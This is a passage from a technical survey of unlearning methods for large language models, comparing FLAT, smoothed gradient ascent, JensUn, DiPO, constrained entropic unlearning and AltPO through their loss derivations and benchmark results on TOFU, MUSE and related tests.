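None of the FLAT runs came near the target on privacy, which the paper lists as its main limitation. The paper also warns against trusting the privacy score, because the underlying attack gives unstable results and may detect differences in date between the forget articles and the unseen ones. But it describes the division of the articles as random, which should make a systematic difference in date unlikely.

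### What the ablations show

To test FLAT's reweighting, Wang, Wei and colleagues compared the KL version with three other losses that use the same template pairs: DPO, DPO without its reference model, and SimPO, which also averages over tokens. They used Llama-2-7B and TOFU's 1% split. The first two columns of the table should be high and the last two low:

| Loss | ROUGE, retain set | Probability, retain set | ROUGE, forget set | Probability, forget set |
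|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.885 | 0.962 | 0.586 | 0.873 |
| DPO without reference model | 0.874 | 0.958 | 0.402 | 0.815 |
| SimPO | 0.876 | 0.958 | 0.409 | 0.813 |
| FLAT, KL | 0.875 | 0.968 | 0.520 | 0.759 |

The paper concludes that FLAT does best because it has the most top scores across twelve measures. The differences in retention are tiny. On the forget set, FLAT gives the right answer a lower probability than the other methods do, but at 0.76 per token it is still high, and the model's replies overlap more with the right answer than they do under SimPO. On the Harry Potter text, FLAT's forget gap was 0.21, against 0.27 for SimPO and 0.29 for DPO without a reference model.

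This ablation does not isolate the effect of the f-divergence. Going from SimPO to FLAT replaces the logarithms with probabilities and the shared weight with two weights at once. A cleaner control would be the loss P_f − P_e, which keeps the averaging and sets both factors to 1. If it performed as well as the four versions of FLAT, the divergence would be unnecessary. The paper does not report this test, but the small range of the factors suggests the results would be close, at least on TOFU.

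In a more informative part of the ablation, Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced the template pairs with retain data but kept the same KL loss. The probability of the forget answers fell from 0.76 to 0.33, and ROUGE on the retain set rose from 0.88 to 0.92, though scores on real authors and general facts were mostly a little lower. FLAT thus forgot more and preserved more knowledge of the retained authors when it used retain data, which it was designed to do without. This result is hard to reconcile with the argument that retain data blur the boundary between the forget and retain sets. This version also did better than GA with ordinary retain training, which left the probability of the forget answers at 0.42 and retain ROUGE at 0.89.

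The last ablation replaced the template "I don't know" with ordinary answers chosen at random. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, this raised retain-set ROUGE from about 0.88 to between 0.95 and 0.97, but forget quality fell from between 0.03 and 0.05 to about 0.01 or less, and model utility fell from 0.64 to 0.62. In this test, refusals were therefore better for forgetting, while ordinary answers were better for preserving the model's replies about other authors. On the Harry Potter text, the change made almost no difference. The random answers were unrelated to the prompts, so the ablation did not test plausible answers written for each prompt.

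### FLAT in later comparisons

Later papers that used FLAT as a baseline found it less effective. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, reran the Pearson version on TOFU's 1% split. With Llama-2-7B, its forget quality was 0.003 instead of the original paper's 0.054, a gap of 16/40 from the retrained model instead of 12/40. It also did worse with OPT-2.7B, where retain-set ROUGE was 0.50 instead of 0.71. With Phi-1.5, its forget quality was better, at 0.054 instead of 0.014. Jiaheng Wei worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the lower scores. Such large differences on a 40-question test are another reason not to rank losses by a single run.

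Pang and colleagues propose smoothed gradient ascent (SGA), which unlearns with little or no retain data. It pairs each forget answer with K − 1 examples of what they call normal data and uses a parameter r to set the weights. The model unlearns text with a negative weight and learns text with a positive one. The forget answer has weight −(1 − r(K − 1)/K), and each normal example has weight −r/K. With r = 0, SGA is the same as GA. With K = 5 and r = −4, the forget answer has weight −4.2 and each of the four normal examples has weight 0.8, so the model learns the normal examples while it unlearns the answer.

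In the main TOFU experiment, the companions were similar examples from the retain set, so SGA still used retain data. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the companions instead, forget quality with Llama-2-7B rose from 0.007 to 0.27 at the best value of r, and utility rose from 0.60 to 0.62. On Phi-1.5, the generated companions lowered forget quality from 0.10 to 0.007. On MUSE's news articles, SGA reduced knowledge of the retain set to 1.9, far below the 38.5 that FLAT scored with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Pang and colleagues compared SGA only with FLAT's Pearson version, which had scored 0.2.

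Their Harry Potter and MUSE scores for FLAT are taken from the original paper. *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same TOFU scores for Llama-2-7B as Pang, Zheng and colleagues, so these are not a further test of FLAT. It also compares FLAT with RULE, a newer approach that uses reinforcement learning to train the model to refuse forget questions. On the same split, RULE reached a forget quality of 0.17 and a utility of 0.615, against 0.003 and 0.630 for FLAT.

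In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) independently tested FLAT on programming tasks. They used CodeLlama-7B to compare FLAT's KL version, GA, DPO and NPO with their own method, PROD. The three tasks were to forget 100 copyrighted code files, forget insecure code, and stop suggesting outdated library functions. They measured general ability by the share of programming problems that the model still solved.

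To combine forgetting and ability, they counted how often one method's result was at least as good as another's on both and strictly better on one. A higher share is better:

| Method | Copyrighted code | Insecure code | Outdated functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.315 |
| DPO | 0.036 | 0.000 | 0.206 |
| NPO | 0.006 | 0.245 | 0.516 |
| FLAT, KL | 0.000 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| PROD | 0.418 | 0.704 | 0.580 |

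FLAT came last on two of the three tasks and second to last on the third, and even GA did better on all three. On the copyrighted files, the existing methods made models forget roughly 90% of the text by the paper's measure, but the models also lost more than 60% of their programming ability. Jiang and colleagues suggest that code is easier to damage than prose because it depends on strict syntax. Some models refused to write code at all, and others repeated one common token.

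The set-up disadvantaged FLAT in some respects. Jiang and colleagues chose each method's learning rate by forgetting alone, which favours high rates. The lowest rate they tried was 10⁻⁶, which is five times the rate Wang, Wei and colleagues used for Harry Potter, though below the 10⁻⁵ that Wang, Wei and colleagues used for Llama-2-7B on TOFU. Jiang and colleagues also tested only the KL version, citing its better results in the original study, although it was the version that left the model with no retained knowledge on MUSE. The code paper prints FLAT's loss with a plus sign where the original has a minus, which would train the model to produce the forget answer, but the high forgetting scores suggest that this is a misprint and not an error in the experiment.

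## What changes when the loss compares whole next-token distributions?

FLAT derives its losses from f-divergences, but like GA, NPO and WGA, it scores an answer by the probabilities of the answer's tokens. At each position, a language model divides its probability among a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, and these losses use only one of those probabilities. If the probability of "Karachi" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss is the same whether the missing 0.8 goes to "Lahore" or to gibberish.

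A loss that compares whole distributions has a target value for every token, so it can also determine where the probability goes. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), for example, uses the KL divergence between the model's prediction p and a target distribution r, which has the gradient

Σ_v p(v) · log(p(v)/r(v)) · ∇log p(v)

The logarithm is positive for tokens the model makes more likely than their target probability, which training tends to push down, and negative for tokens below their target, which it tends to push up.

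Three methods from 2025 compare whole distributions but use different targets. JensUn uses a refusal, Distribution Preference Optimization uses a flatter version of the model's own prediction, and *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* uses the uniform distribution. None of their forget losses singles out the token to be forgotten. JensUn uses the forget answer only for its length, and the other two use it only as context for predicting the next token.

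### JensUn's two terms

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, pair each forget prompt with the refusal "No idea", repeated and cut off to match the original answer's length. The target at each position is one-hot, with probability 1 on the refusal's token and 0 on every other. The forget loss sums the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between this target and the model's prediction over all positions.

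For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, the JSD is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

This JSD is half the size of the version that FLAT uses. M gives each token at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so the ratios of P to M and Q to M never exceed 2. Therefore, neither KL term can exceed log 2, and neither can the JSD. The KL divergence between P and Q has no upper limit. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the JSD rather than the KL divergence for this reason when it compares predictions that may hardly overlap.

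With a one-hot target, the JSD depends on just one number. Let q be the model's probability for the target token. M then gives that token (1 + q)/2 and every other token half its current probability, so the two KL terms are

KL(target‖M) = log[2/(1 + q)]

KL(model‖M) = q log[2q/(1 + q)] + (1 − q) log 2

Half their sum is

JSD = log 2 + ½[q log q − (1 + q) log(1 + q)]

At each position, JensUn's forget loss is log 2, or about 0.69, when the model gives the refusal's token a probability q of 0, and it falls to zero at q = 1. The loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability, so it also scores a single token per position, though that token comes from the refusal.

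The retain term does use the whole distribution, since it is the JSD between the model's and the reference model's predictions at each token of a retain answer. It reaches its minimum when the model predicts exactly what it did before unlearning, whereas ordinary retain training keeps making the recorded answer more likely.

A developer can compute the reference model's predictions once and store them, so training needs only one model in memory. Singh and colleagues say this keeps the method practical at larger scales, but the files can be big. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and two bytes per value, the predictions for a million retain tokens take up about 256 gigabytes. Storing probabilities for only the most likely tokens might be enough. In the high-divergence samples examined in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, 20 tokens accounted for over 90%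 of the JSD.

### Why the first steps matter

To see how strongly the forget loss pushes, differentiate it with respect to q. As *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) points out in its own derivation for a different use, both KL terms contribute, because M contains the model's prediction. The result is ½ log[q/(1 + q)]. A change in the target token's logit, its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities, changes q at the rate q(1 − q), so the gradient on that logit is

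½ q(1 − q) log[q/(1 + q)]

The gradient is negative, so gradient descent raises the logit. The KL divergence from the target to the model is −log q, so minimizing it is the same as ordinary training on the refusal. Its gradient is −(1 − q). Singh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the sum of absolute gradients over all the logits, which is twice as large in magnitude in both cases.

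| Probability of the target token | Size of KL gradient | Size of JSD gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

The KL gradient is largest at the start of training, when the model almost never replies "No idea". The JSD gradient is close to zero at that point, peaks at about 0.15 when the target token's probability q is near 0.32, and then falls. FLAT's template term is also weak for unlikely tokens, in proportion to q(1 − q). JensUn multiplies q(1 − q) by ½ log[(1 + q)/q], a factor of about 3.5 at q = 0.001.

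The log 2 bound on the loss therefore matters less than the shape of its gradient. KL is unbounded, but its gradient shrinks as the model learns the refusal, so training doesn't diverge as it does with GA. According to Singh and colleagues, the problem is that the retain gradient starts at zero, because the model still matches its reference. The KL forget term can then change the model a great deal before the retain term has much effect.

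Singh and colleagues trained with AdamW, which largely cancels a gradient's overall size, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean a small first step. But the balance between the forget and retain terms still matters. For small departures from the reference model, the retain gradient under JSD is a quarter of its size under KL. At q = 0.001 the forget gradient is about 290 times smaller, so with equal weights, JSD shifts the balance toward retention by a factor of about 70. At q = 0.5 the balance is nearly the same for both, so JSD behaves like KL except that forgetting starts later.

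The delay can also prevent forgetting. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, accuracy on the forget set stayed at or below 2% for retain weights from 0.5 to 2, but rose to 38% at a weight of 3 and 48% at 5. A strong retain term can probably keep the refusal at a low probability, where JSD provides little gradient to raise it.

### How JensUn did in tests

Singh and colleagues wrote a benchmark called Less Prominent Facts (LPF). Its 100 forget questions cover five historical events, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. Another 400 questions on related events serve as retain data, and 100 more test retention on events that do not appear in training. Most models know these facts from pretraining, but less firmly than they know facts about celebrities.

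As in the tests of ATWU, a language model judges the answers, and the worst result for each forget question counts. Here it covers 15 paraphrases, each with and without retain examples in the prompt. In a check of 360 of the judge's verdicts, six human evaluators were unanimous on 96.7%. The win rate compares the unlearned model's replies to general instructions with the original model's, and 0.5 means that neither is better. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

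| Method | Forget accuracy, worst case | Retain accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
| GA with retain training | 2% | 46.8% | 0.22 |
| DPO | 32% | 54.3% | 0.42 |
| NPO | 6% | 44.8% | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 32% | 50.4% | 0.10 |
| RMU | 12% | 59.1% | 0.37 |
| KL to the same refusal | 1% | 51.3% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

JensUn removed all the targeted knowledge that the test could detect and had the best win rate. It did about as well on two other models, with forget accuracies of 3% on Phi-3-Mini and 1% on Llama-3.1-8B.

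Some of JensUn's advantage over GA, NPO and SimNPO may come from the retain term, because those three methods trained on the retain answers. LPF's answers are a few words long, so this training can damage longer replies. In one GA run with a heavy retain weight, forget accuracy fell only from 76% to 67%, yet the win rate was 0.18. The models also memorized the retain questions. After longer training without paraphrases, SimNPO scored 70% on the retain questions it trained on and 45% on unseen ones, compared with 53% and 60% for the original model. JensUn scored 49% and 50%. Running NPO with JensUn's retain term would show how much the forget loss adds.

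RWKU, the benchmark about public figures, supports this explanation. Its retain texts are paragraphs, and NPO and SimNPO had win rates of 0.48 and 0.47 on it, close to JensUn's 0.52. JensUn still caused far more forgetting. After unlearning ten people with it, Phi-3-Mini correctly answered 6% of the direct questions about them, against 50% with NPO and 43% with SimNPO. But JensUn also lowered accuracy on neighbouring topics from 61% to 42%. With twenty people and the same settings, its forget accuracy rose to 17%.

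JensUn also leaves a clear trace of what it removed. On RWKU, a membership-inference score, meant to indicate whether a text was in the training data, rose from 218 to 1,398 on the forget texts but only from 205 to 315 on the retain texts. An attacker could use this gap to work out whose information had been removed. Singh and colleagues consider these attacks less reliable than their other tests, but the gap is still a concern when unlearning is meant to protect privacy.

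### The KL comparison and relearning

The KL version is the best control for JensUn because it uses the same refusal and also keeps the model close to its reference. It forgot almost as completely, but its win rate was 0.36, compared with 0.48 for JensUn. Each win rate comes from about 300 comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. At a lower learning rate, the KL version's forget accuracy was still 66%, yet its win rate had already fallen to 0.42. That fits the claim that KL damages the model early, although the 0.42 comes from only 100 comparisons.

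For this result, Singh and colleagues report only two learning rates and one retain weight for KL, but five retain weights for JensUn. Given the calculation above, KL might do much better with a retain weight that starts high and then falls.

The relearning test asks how easily the facts return. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model for 600 steps, either on 200 unrelated questions or on LPF's retain questions, and then measured worst-case forget accuracy again:

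| Method and length of unlearning | Before | After unrelated questions | After retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA with retain training, 200 steps | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL, 200 steps | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU, 200 steps | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| KL, 400 steps | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU, 400 steps | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

After the default 200 steps, JensUn resists the retain questions no better than RMU. It is clearly better only after 400 steps, and it can train that long because its win rate doesn't fall. Forget accuracy reaches zero within about 100 steps. The damage to retained knowledge is greatest in the first 50 steps, and most of the recovery comes later.

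KL had the same target, but training on the retain questions undid about two-thirds of its forgetting. JensUn's learning rate, more than three times as high as KL's, may also explain part of the difference, because a model that has moved further may take more training to restore. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because GA used the same rate as JensUn and relearned the most.

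Two harder attacks also recovered little. After 1,000 steps of training on the forget questions for two of the five events, the model answered 9 of the 60 questions about the other three. Reducing the precision of the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which has restored knowledge after other methods, recovered nothing.

These tests measure what the model answers, so a very durable habit of refusing could also pass them. Some evidence suggests the habit is not spreading much. On 4,000 versions of the retain training questions, only 4.2% of replies were refusals or broken repetitions of one. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9% for those about the Cod Wars, and it could be higher on questions that were not in training. The refusal's wording seems to matter little for forgetting. Forget accuracy was still zero when the target was "Don't know that", though the win rate was 0.44.

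### Preferred and rejected distributions

DPO needs a preferred answer, and NPO does without one. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Preference Optimization*, avoid writing one by building a preferred and a rejected distribution from the model's own logits. Their method, DiPO, selects the likeliest tokens at each position, at least 5% of the vocabulary, and copies their logits into a vector m, with zeros everywhere else. With z for the full set of logits and α for a scale, the two distributions are

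π_f = softmax(z − αm), which promotes forgetting

π_m = softmax(z + αm), which strengthens the memory

Softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. Here is a small example with four tokens, of which the top two are selected, and α = 0.5:

| Token | Logit | Now | π_f | π_m | π_f − π_m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 87.9% | 65.7% | 95.3% | −0.30 |
| B | 6 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 4.7% | +0.19 |
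| C | 2 | 0.2% | 8.9% | 0.004% | +0.09 |
| D | 0 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 0.0006% | +0.01 |

The construction relies on the selected logits being positive. Lowering every logit by 10 leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it can make the selected logits negative. Subtracting half of a negative logit raises it, so π_f would then favour the top two tokens over C and D even more than the model already does.

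Qin and colleagues put these distributions into a DPO-style loss made of four KL divergences. Writing π_w for the preferred distribution and π_l for the rejected one, most of the terms cancel and leave

L_DiPO = −log σ(s), where s = β Σ_t Σ_v [π_w(v) − π_l(v)] · log(p(v)/p_ref(v))

For forget data, π_f is preferred and π_m is rejected. For retain data, the roles are reversed. The differences π_w(v) − π_l(v) add up to zero over the vocabulary, so if training holds both distributions fixed, the gradient on a token's logit is simply

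−β · σ(−s) · [π_w(v) − π_l(v)]

The last column of the table therefore shows the direction and relative size of each push. The factor σ(−s) is another example of saturation weighting: it starts at one half and shrinks as the model moves toward the preferred distribution. The reference model enters only through this factor, as in NPO.

The formula does not include the forgotten token. If that token is A, the model's first choice, DiPO lowers it, but if it is B, DiPO raises it more than any other token. The pseudo-code builds both distributions from the model in training, so a forgotten token should fall only until it is level with the next most likely token, after which both fall slowly. One of the sample answers from TOFU may reflect this. The fictional author writes in English, and the DiPO model replies that her earlier works were in English and her newest are in Chinese. Qin and colleagues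 mark this as successful forgetting, although the reply still includes the correct answer.

### DiPO against NPO

On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, Qin and colleagues compared DiPO with NPO plus ordinary retain training. The scores are averages over five runs and give forget quality followed by model utility:

| Split and epoch | NPO with retain training | DiPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, best epoch | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.59 |
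| 5%, best epoch | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.56 |
| 10%, best epoch | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.86 / 0.57 |
| 10%, final epoch | 0.17 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.56 |

All of these values pass the 0.05 threshold. On the 10% split, 0.45 and 0.86 correspond to gaps of roughly 0.06 and 0.04 between the distributions of truth ratios. The last row is more useful in practice because it shows that DiPO holds its score to the end of training, while NPO's score declines after a peak that a developer can't locate without a retrained model.

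The result depends on using both DiPO terms. When Qin and colleagues replaced DiPO's retain term with ordinary retain training, forget quality on the 10% split dropped to 0.00003 and utility rose to 0.65. When they combined DiPO's retain term with NPO, utility fell to 0.004. A likely reason is that this retain term increases the model's confidence in its current predictions. Once NPO has made a prediction on retain data wrong, the term would reinforce the error, whereas training on the recorded answers would correct it.

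DiPO did less well at forgetting real text. On MUSE's news articles, it kept 51.5 of the original model's 54.3 points of retained knowledge, against 40.5 for NPO with retain training. But its knowledge of the forget set fell only from 62.9 to 53.2, while a retrained model scores 33.1. Its privacy score of 98.1 was nearly as bad as NPO's 105.8, and Qin and colleagues list this as a limitation. When they ran DiPO on TOFU's 10% split without retain data, forget quality reached about 0.51, but utility fell from 0.62 to about 0.18.

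### Flattening the logits

A forget loss can also do without any preferred output. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, train the model to have no preference among tokens after a forget prompt. For each position in the forget answer, their loss is

(largest logit − average logit)²

and it reaches zero only when all logits are equal, which makes every token equally likely. The loss also controls the likeliest token directly. If the margin between the largest and the average logit is at most δ and the vocabulary has V tokens, no token can have a probability above

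1 / [1 + (V − 1) · exp(−Vδ/(V − 1))]

The bound is tight when all tokens except the top one have equal logits. With V = 100,000, a margin of 10 allows a top probability of 18%, a margin of 5 allows 0.15%, and a margin of 1 allows less than 0.003%.

A more familiar way to flatten predictions is to maximize their entropy, for example by training toward the uniform distribution. The gradient on a logit is then p − 1/V, which becomes very small as the prediction flattens. At a margin of 1 with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it is about 0.00002 for the top token, while the gradient of the squared margin is about 2. The squared-margin gradient also vanishes at the uniform distribution, but far more slowly, although Entesari and colleagues describe it as non-vanishing.

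At the start of training, this loss has a large gradient, whereas JensUn's is small. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the other tokens are equally likely, the margin is about 16 and the gradient on the top logit is about 32. The loss can't fall below zero, but neither it nor its gradient has an upper limit, so something else has to protect the model in the early steps.

That protection is meant to come from a constraint. Instead of adding a retain term with a fixed weight λ, Entesari and colleagues minimize the forget loss subject to

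retain loss ≤ ε, with ε = (1 + α) × the retain loss before unlearning

where α, which has nothing to do with DiPO's α, is the fraction by which the developer allows the retain loss to grow. Their primal-dual algorithm begins with some epochs at a fixed λ. After that, it follows each update of the model with an update of the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (retain loss − ε))

Suppose ε is 0.3 and η is 0.1. A retain loss of 0.5 adds 0.02 to λ, and a retain loss of 0.2 subtracts 0.01. If the retain loss stays below ε for long enough, λ reaches zero and training focuses only on forgetting. With a fixed λ, training would keep lowering a retain loss that was already low enough, which can make the model overfit the retain set. The proof that this procedure solves the constrained problem requires convex losses over a convex set of models. Entesari and colleagues concede that this may not hold for a real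 network, so ε is more a target than a guarantee.

On TOFU's 10% split, they measured forget success, the harmonic mean of the truth ratio and two scores for how far the model has moved from the right answer. The table gives model utility, then forget success:

| Model | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.595 / 0.194 | 0.660 / 0.083 | 0.628 / 0.013 |
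| Retrained | 0.590 / 0.691 | 0.645 / 0.694 | 0.649 / 0.693 |
| NPO | 0.475 / 0.672 | 0.514 / 0.676 | 0.652 / 0.739 |
| RMU | 0.570 / 0.689 | 0.644 / 0.561 | 0.657 / 0.900 |
| Constrained flattening | 0.602 / 0.740 | 0.680 / 0.914 | 0.725 / 0.960 |

Constrained flattening has the highest forget success and utility on all three models. But it overshoots the retrained model by a wide margin on the two larger models, which is a drawback if the goal is influence removal. The comparison changes both the forget loss and the handling of λ at once, and every baseline ran with λ = 1.

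On MUSE's news articles, the advantage disappears. With Llama-2-7B, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.555 to 0.397, below the 0.482 achieved by GA with a retain term, although forgetting was somewhat better. With Llama-2-13B, GA with a retain term was slightly better on both scores. The constraint limits the average loss on retain text, which evidently doesn't ensure that the model can still answer questions about that text.

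### What the methods need and how the models reply

| | JensUn | DiPO | Constrained flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target string | A short refusal | None | None |
| Reference model | For the retain term; predictions can be stored | For both terms | Only to set the retain budget |
| Retain data | Required | Required to keep most of the utility | Required |
| Reply to a forget prompt | A refusal, often repetitive | A fluent answer, possibly invented | Incoherent text |

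JensUn's target string is easy to supply because the same two words work for every prompt. Retain data are harder to supply, and all three methods need them. A developer with only forget data could run DiPO's forget term alone, but Qin and colleagues found that this reduces utility.

The choice of method may depend on the replies it produces. A refusal is safe for a question about weapons, but it also reveals that the model has been trained not to answer. Singh and colleagues suggest filtering JensUn's output into a more coherent refusal. DiPO's fluent answers hide the removal better, but an invented statement about a real person can replace the old privacy problem with a new one. Flattening makes it most obvious that something is missing. On Llama-3.2-3B, the judge gave it a fluency score of 7.8 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for NPO. Entesari and colleagues attribute the drop to incoherent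 replies to forget prompts.

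## What do alternative answers add to negative examples?

A loss such as NPO lowers the probability of the forget answer without specifying a replacement. Other text must become more likely, but the loss does not favour a sensible reply. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from TOFU, where a Llama-2-7B model had to forget that the father of the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer. After unlearning with NPO, the model's answer to a question about the father's profession began "bHs she San's his el friend".

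TOFU's two main scores miss this failure because neither is computed from the model's replies to forget questions. The failure also harms privacy, since a model that breaks down when certain names are mentioned reveals which names someone asked to have removed.

A template answer such as "I don't know" would give the model something to say in place of the forgotten answer, but it is far from what the model would otherwise say about an author. Mekala and colleagues argue that teaching the model to give this template therefore takes larger changes to the weights, which can damage other answers. Their method, alternate preference optimization (AltPO), instead teaches the model several plausible false answers to each forget question.

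### Plausible answers in place of the true one

The model writes the alternate answers itself before unlearning starts. Its prompt contains the question, the true answer and an instruction to write another version with different but plausible facts. Mekala and colleagues sampled five alternates per question. When asked about the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, the model produced these:

| Answer | Father | Mother |
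|---|---|---|
| True answer | civil engineer | unemployed |
| Alternate 1 | florist | chef |
| Alternates 2 and 3 (identical) | chef | scientist |
| Alternate 4 | dentist | financial adviser |
| Alternate 5 | audiologist | veterinarian |

Trained on only one alternate, the model could replace one confident claim with another. A model that matched these five exactly would give the father's job as chef 40% of the time and as each of the other three jobs 20% of the time. In a sample reply after AltPO, the father was an actor and the mother a military officer. Neither job is in the table, which suggests the model learned to produce new answers, not just repeat the alternates.

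The loss is DPO's, with an alternate as the preferred answer. Write R_a and R_f for the current probabilities of the alternate and the forget answer, each divided by its probability under the reference model. Then

L_AltPO = average over the alternates of −(2/β) · log σ(β log R_a − β log R_f) + λ · training loss on retain answers

As in DPO, the two answers share one weight:

w = 2R_f^β / (R_f^β + R_a^β)

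The weight starts at 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and the forget answer has become 22,000 times less likely. In a twenty-token answer, this takes a drop by a factor of only 1.65 per token. If the alternate is as likely as it was at the start, the weight is 0.54, the same as NPO's. If the alternate has become 22,000 times more likely, the weight is 0.24. As with a template answer, learning the alternate slows the forgetting. Using several alternates limits this effect, because the forget answer is paired with each of them. If there are five alternates and the model has learned one while the other four are unchanged, the average weight is still 0.48.

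### How AltPO did in tests

Mekala and colleagues added two scores for the quality of the replies. For the first, GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply to a forget question was coherent and consistent with the question. A clear refusal passes, but a reply that changes the author's name fails. For the second, a classifier estimated the probability that each reply was not gibberish, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared these estimates with those for a retrained model. The threshold is again 0.05. These are the results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 10% split, averaged over three runs:

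| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Plausible replies | Gibberish test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | below 0.001 | 0.62 | 100% | below 0.001 |
| Retrained | 1 | 0.62 | 100% | 1 |
| GA | below 0.001 | 0.35 | 97% | 0.003 |
| GA with retain training | below 0.001 | 0.64 | 1% | below 0.001 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.68 | 0.64 | 20% | below 0.001 |
| DPO with template answer | 0.37 | 0.59 | 65% | below 0.001 |
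| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 86% | 0.92 |

AltPO and NPO score about the same on TOFU's own metrics, but their replies are very different. Most of AltPO's failures were small changes to names. On the 5% split, forget quality is 0.26 for AltPO and 0.24 for NPO, but 83% of AltPO's replies are plausible, compared with 35% of NPO's. On the 1% split, all replies from DPO with a template answer are plausible, but its utility drops to 0.52.

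The share of plausible replies does not show whether the model has forgotten the fact, since GA scored 97% with a forget quality close to zero. The model before unlearning writes clean text but still fails the gibberish test, so that test also picks up something other than gibberish.

Mekala and colleagues searched the same learning rates and retain weights for each method, which makes this comparison fairer than many. But they chose the settings by forget quality and utility, so they may have passed over a version of NPO that wrote more sensible replies. In a second table for the same split, they report that 52% of NPO's replies were plausible, which is still far below AltPO's share.

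With Llama-3.2-3B, AltPO still beat NPO on forget quality (0.51 against 0.12) and plausible replies (86% against 26%). However, it failed the gibberish test with a p-value of about 0.00003, and utility fell from 0.58 to 0.56.

### Why new answers alone don't erase the old one

If the model learns to say that the father is a florist, it might seem unnecessary to push down "civil engineer" as well. Mekala and colleagues tested this on the 10% split by removing the negative half of the loss. They also tried a version that kept it but used GA in place of the DPO form:

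| Training on the forget prompts | Forget quality | Model utility | Plausible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates only, ordinary training | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.63 | 87% |
| Alternates only, DPO form | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.61 | 95% |
| Alternates, with GA on the forget answer | 0.14 | 0.61 | 49% |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 88% |

With 400 questions, these p-values correspond to gaps between the truth-ratio distributions of about 0.29 and 0.26 for the two versions without negative examples. The gap was 0.34 before unlearning and 0.05 after AltPO. Training on the alternates alone therefore closed less than a quarter of the original gap, even though the replies looked fine.

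The wording of the answers may explain this. The true answer calls Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents "distinguished" before it gives their jobs, while the first alternate calls them "unique". Training on the alternate teaches the model to name a florist after "unique", but does not directly change what it generates after "distinguished". The two answers also share much of their wording, so a training step that makes one more likely can make parts of the other more likely. In terms of the G-effect, their gradients then point partly in the same direction. Forget quality detects what remains because it scores fixed versions of the right answer, regardless of what the model would generate.

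The form of the loss on the negative examples also matters. Gradient ascent (GA) keeps lowering the probability of an answer the model has already forgotten, and about half of the GA version's replies were no longer plausible.

The number of alternates had a large effect too. The last column gives the average probability that the model assigns to its own replies to forget questions:

| Alternates per question | Forget quality | Probability of own replies |
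|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 0.89 |

It is unclear why ten alternates worked less well than five, but the run with ten may have trained too little. To keep compute equal, Mekala and colleagues trained for two epochs with five alternates, and by the same rule a run with ten would last one epoch. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first epoch. If the run with ten followed both rules, it ended just as the learning rate reached its full value.

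### The risk of teaching falsehoods

AltPO trains the model to state things its developers know to be false. This is harmless when the author is fictional, but inventing a job or family history for a real person could do more damage than the true fact the person wanted removed.

Mekala and colleagues acknowledge the problem and answer first that several alternates leave the model unsure of any single falsehood, so a filter on low-confidence output could catch the inventions. They propose such a filter but do not test one, and the reported probabilities suggest it would be difficult. AltPO's replies to forget questions have an average probability of 0.78. A filter would have to let through true answers about retained authors, whose probability some unlearning losses have reduced to between 0.5 and 0.6.

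Their second answer is that a retrained model also makes things up. In their tests it did so with a confidence of 0.89, higher than AltPO's. So if the goal is influence removal, inventing an answer is the correct behaviour. They leave it to developers to decide whether the model should later learn to say that it doesn't know. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a developer who deploys the model is still responsible for what it says about people.

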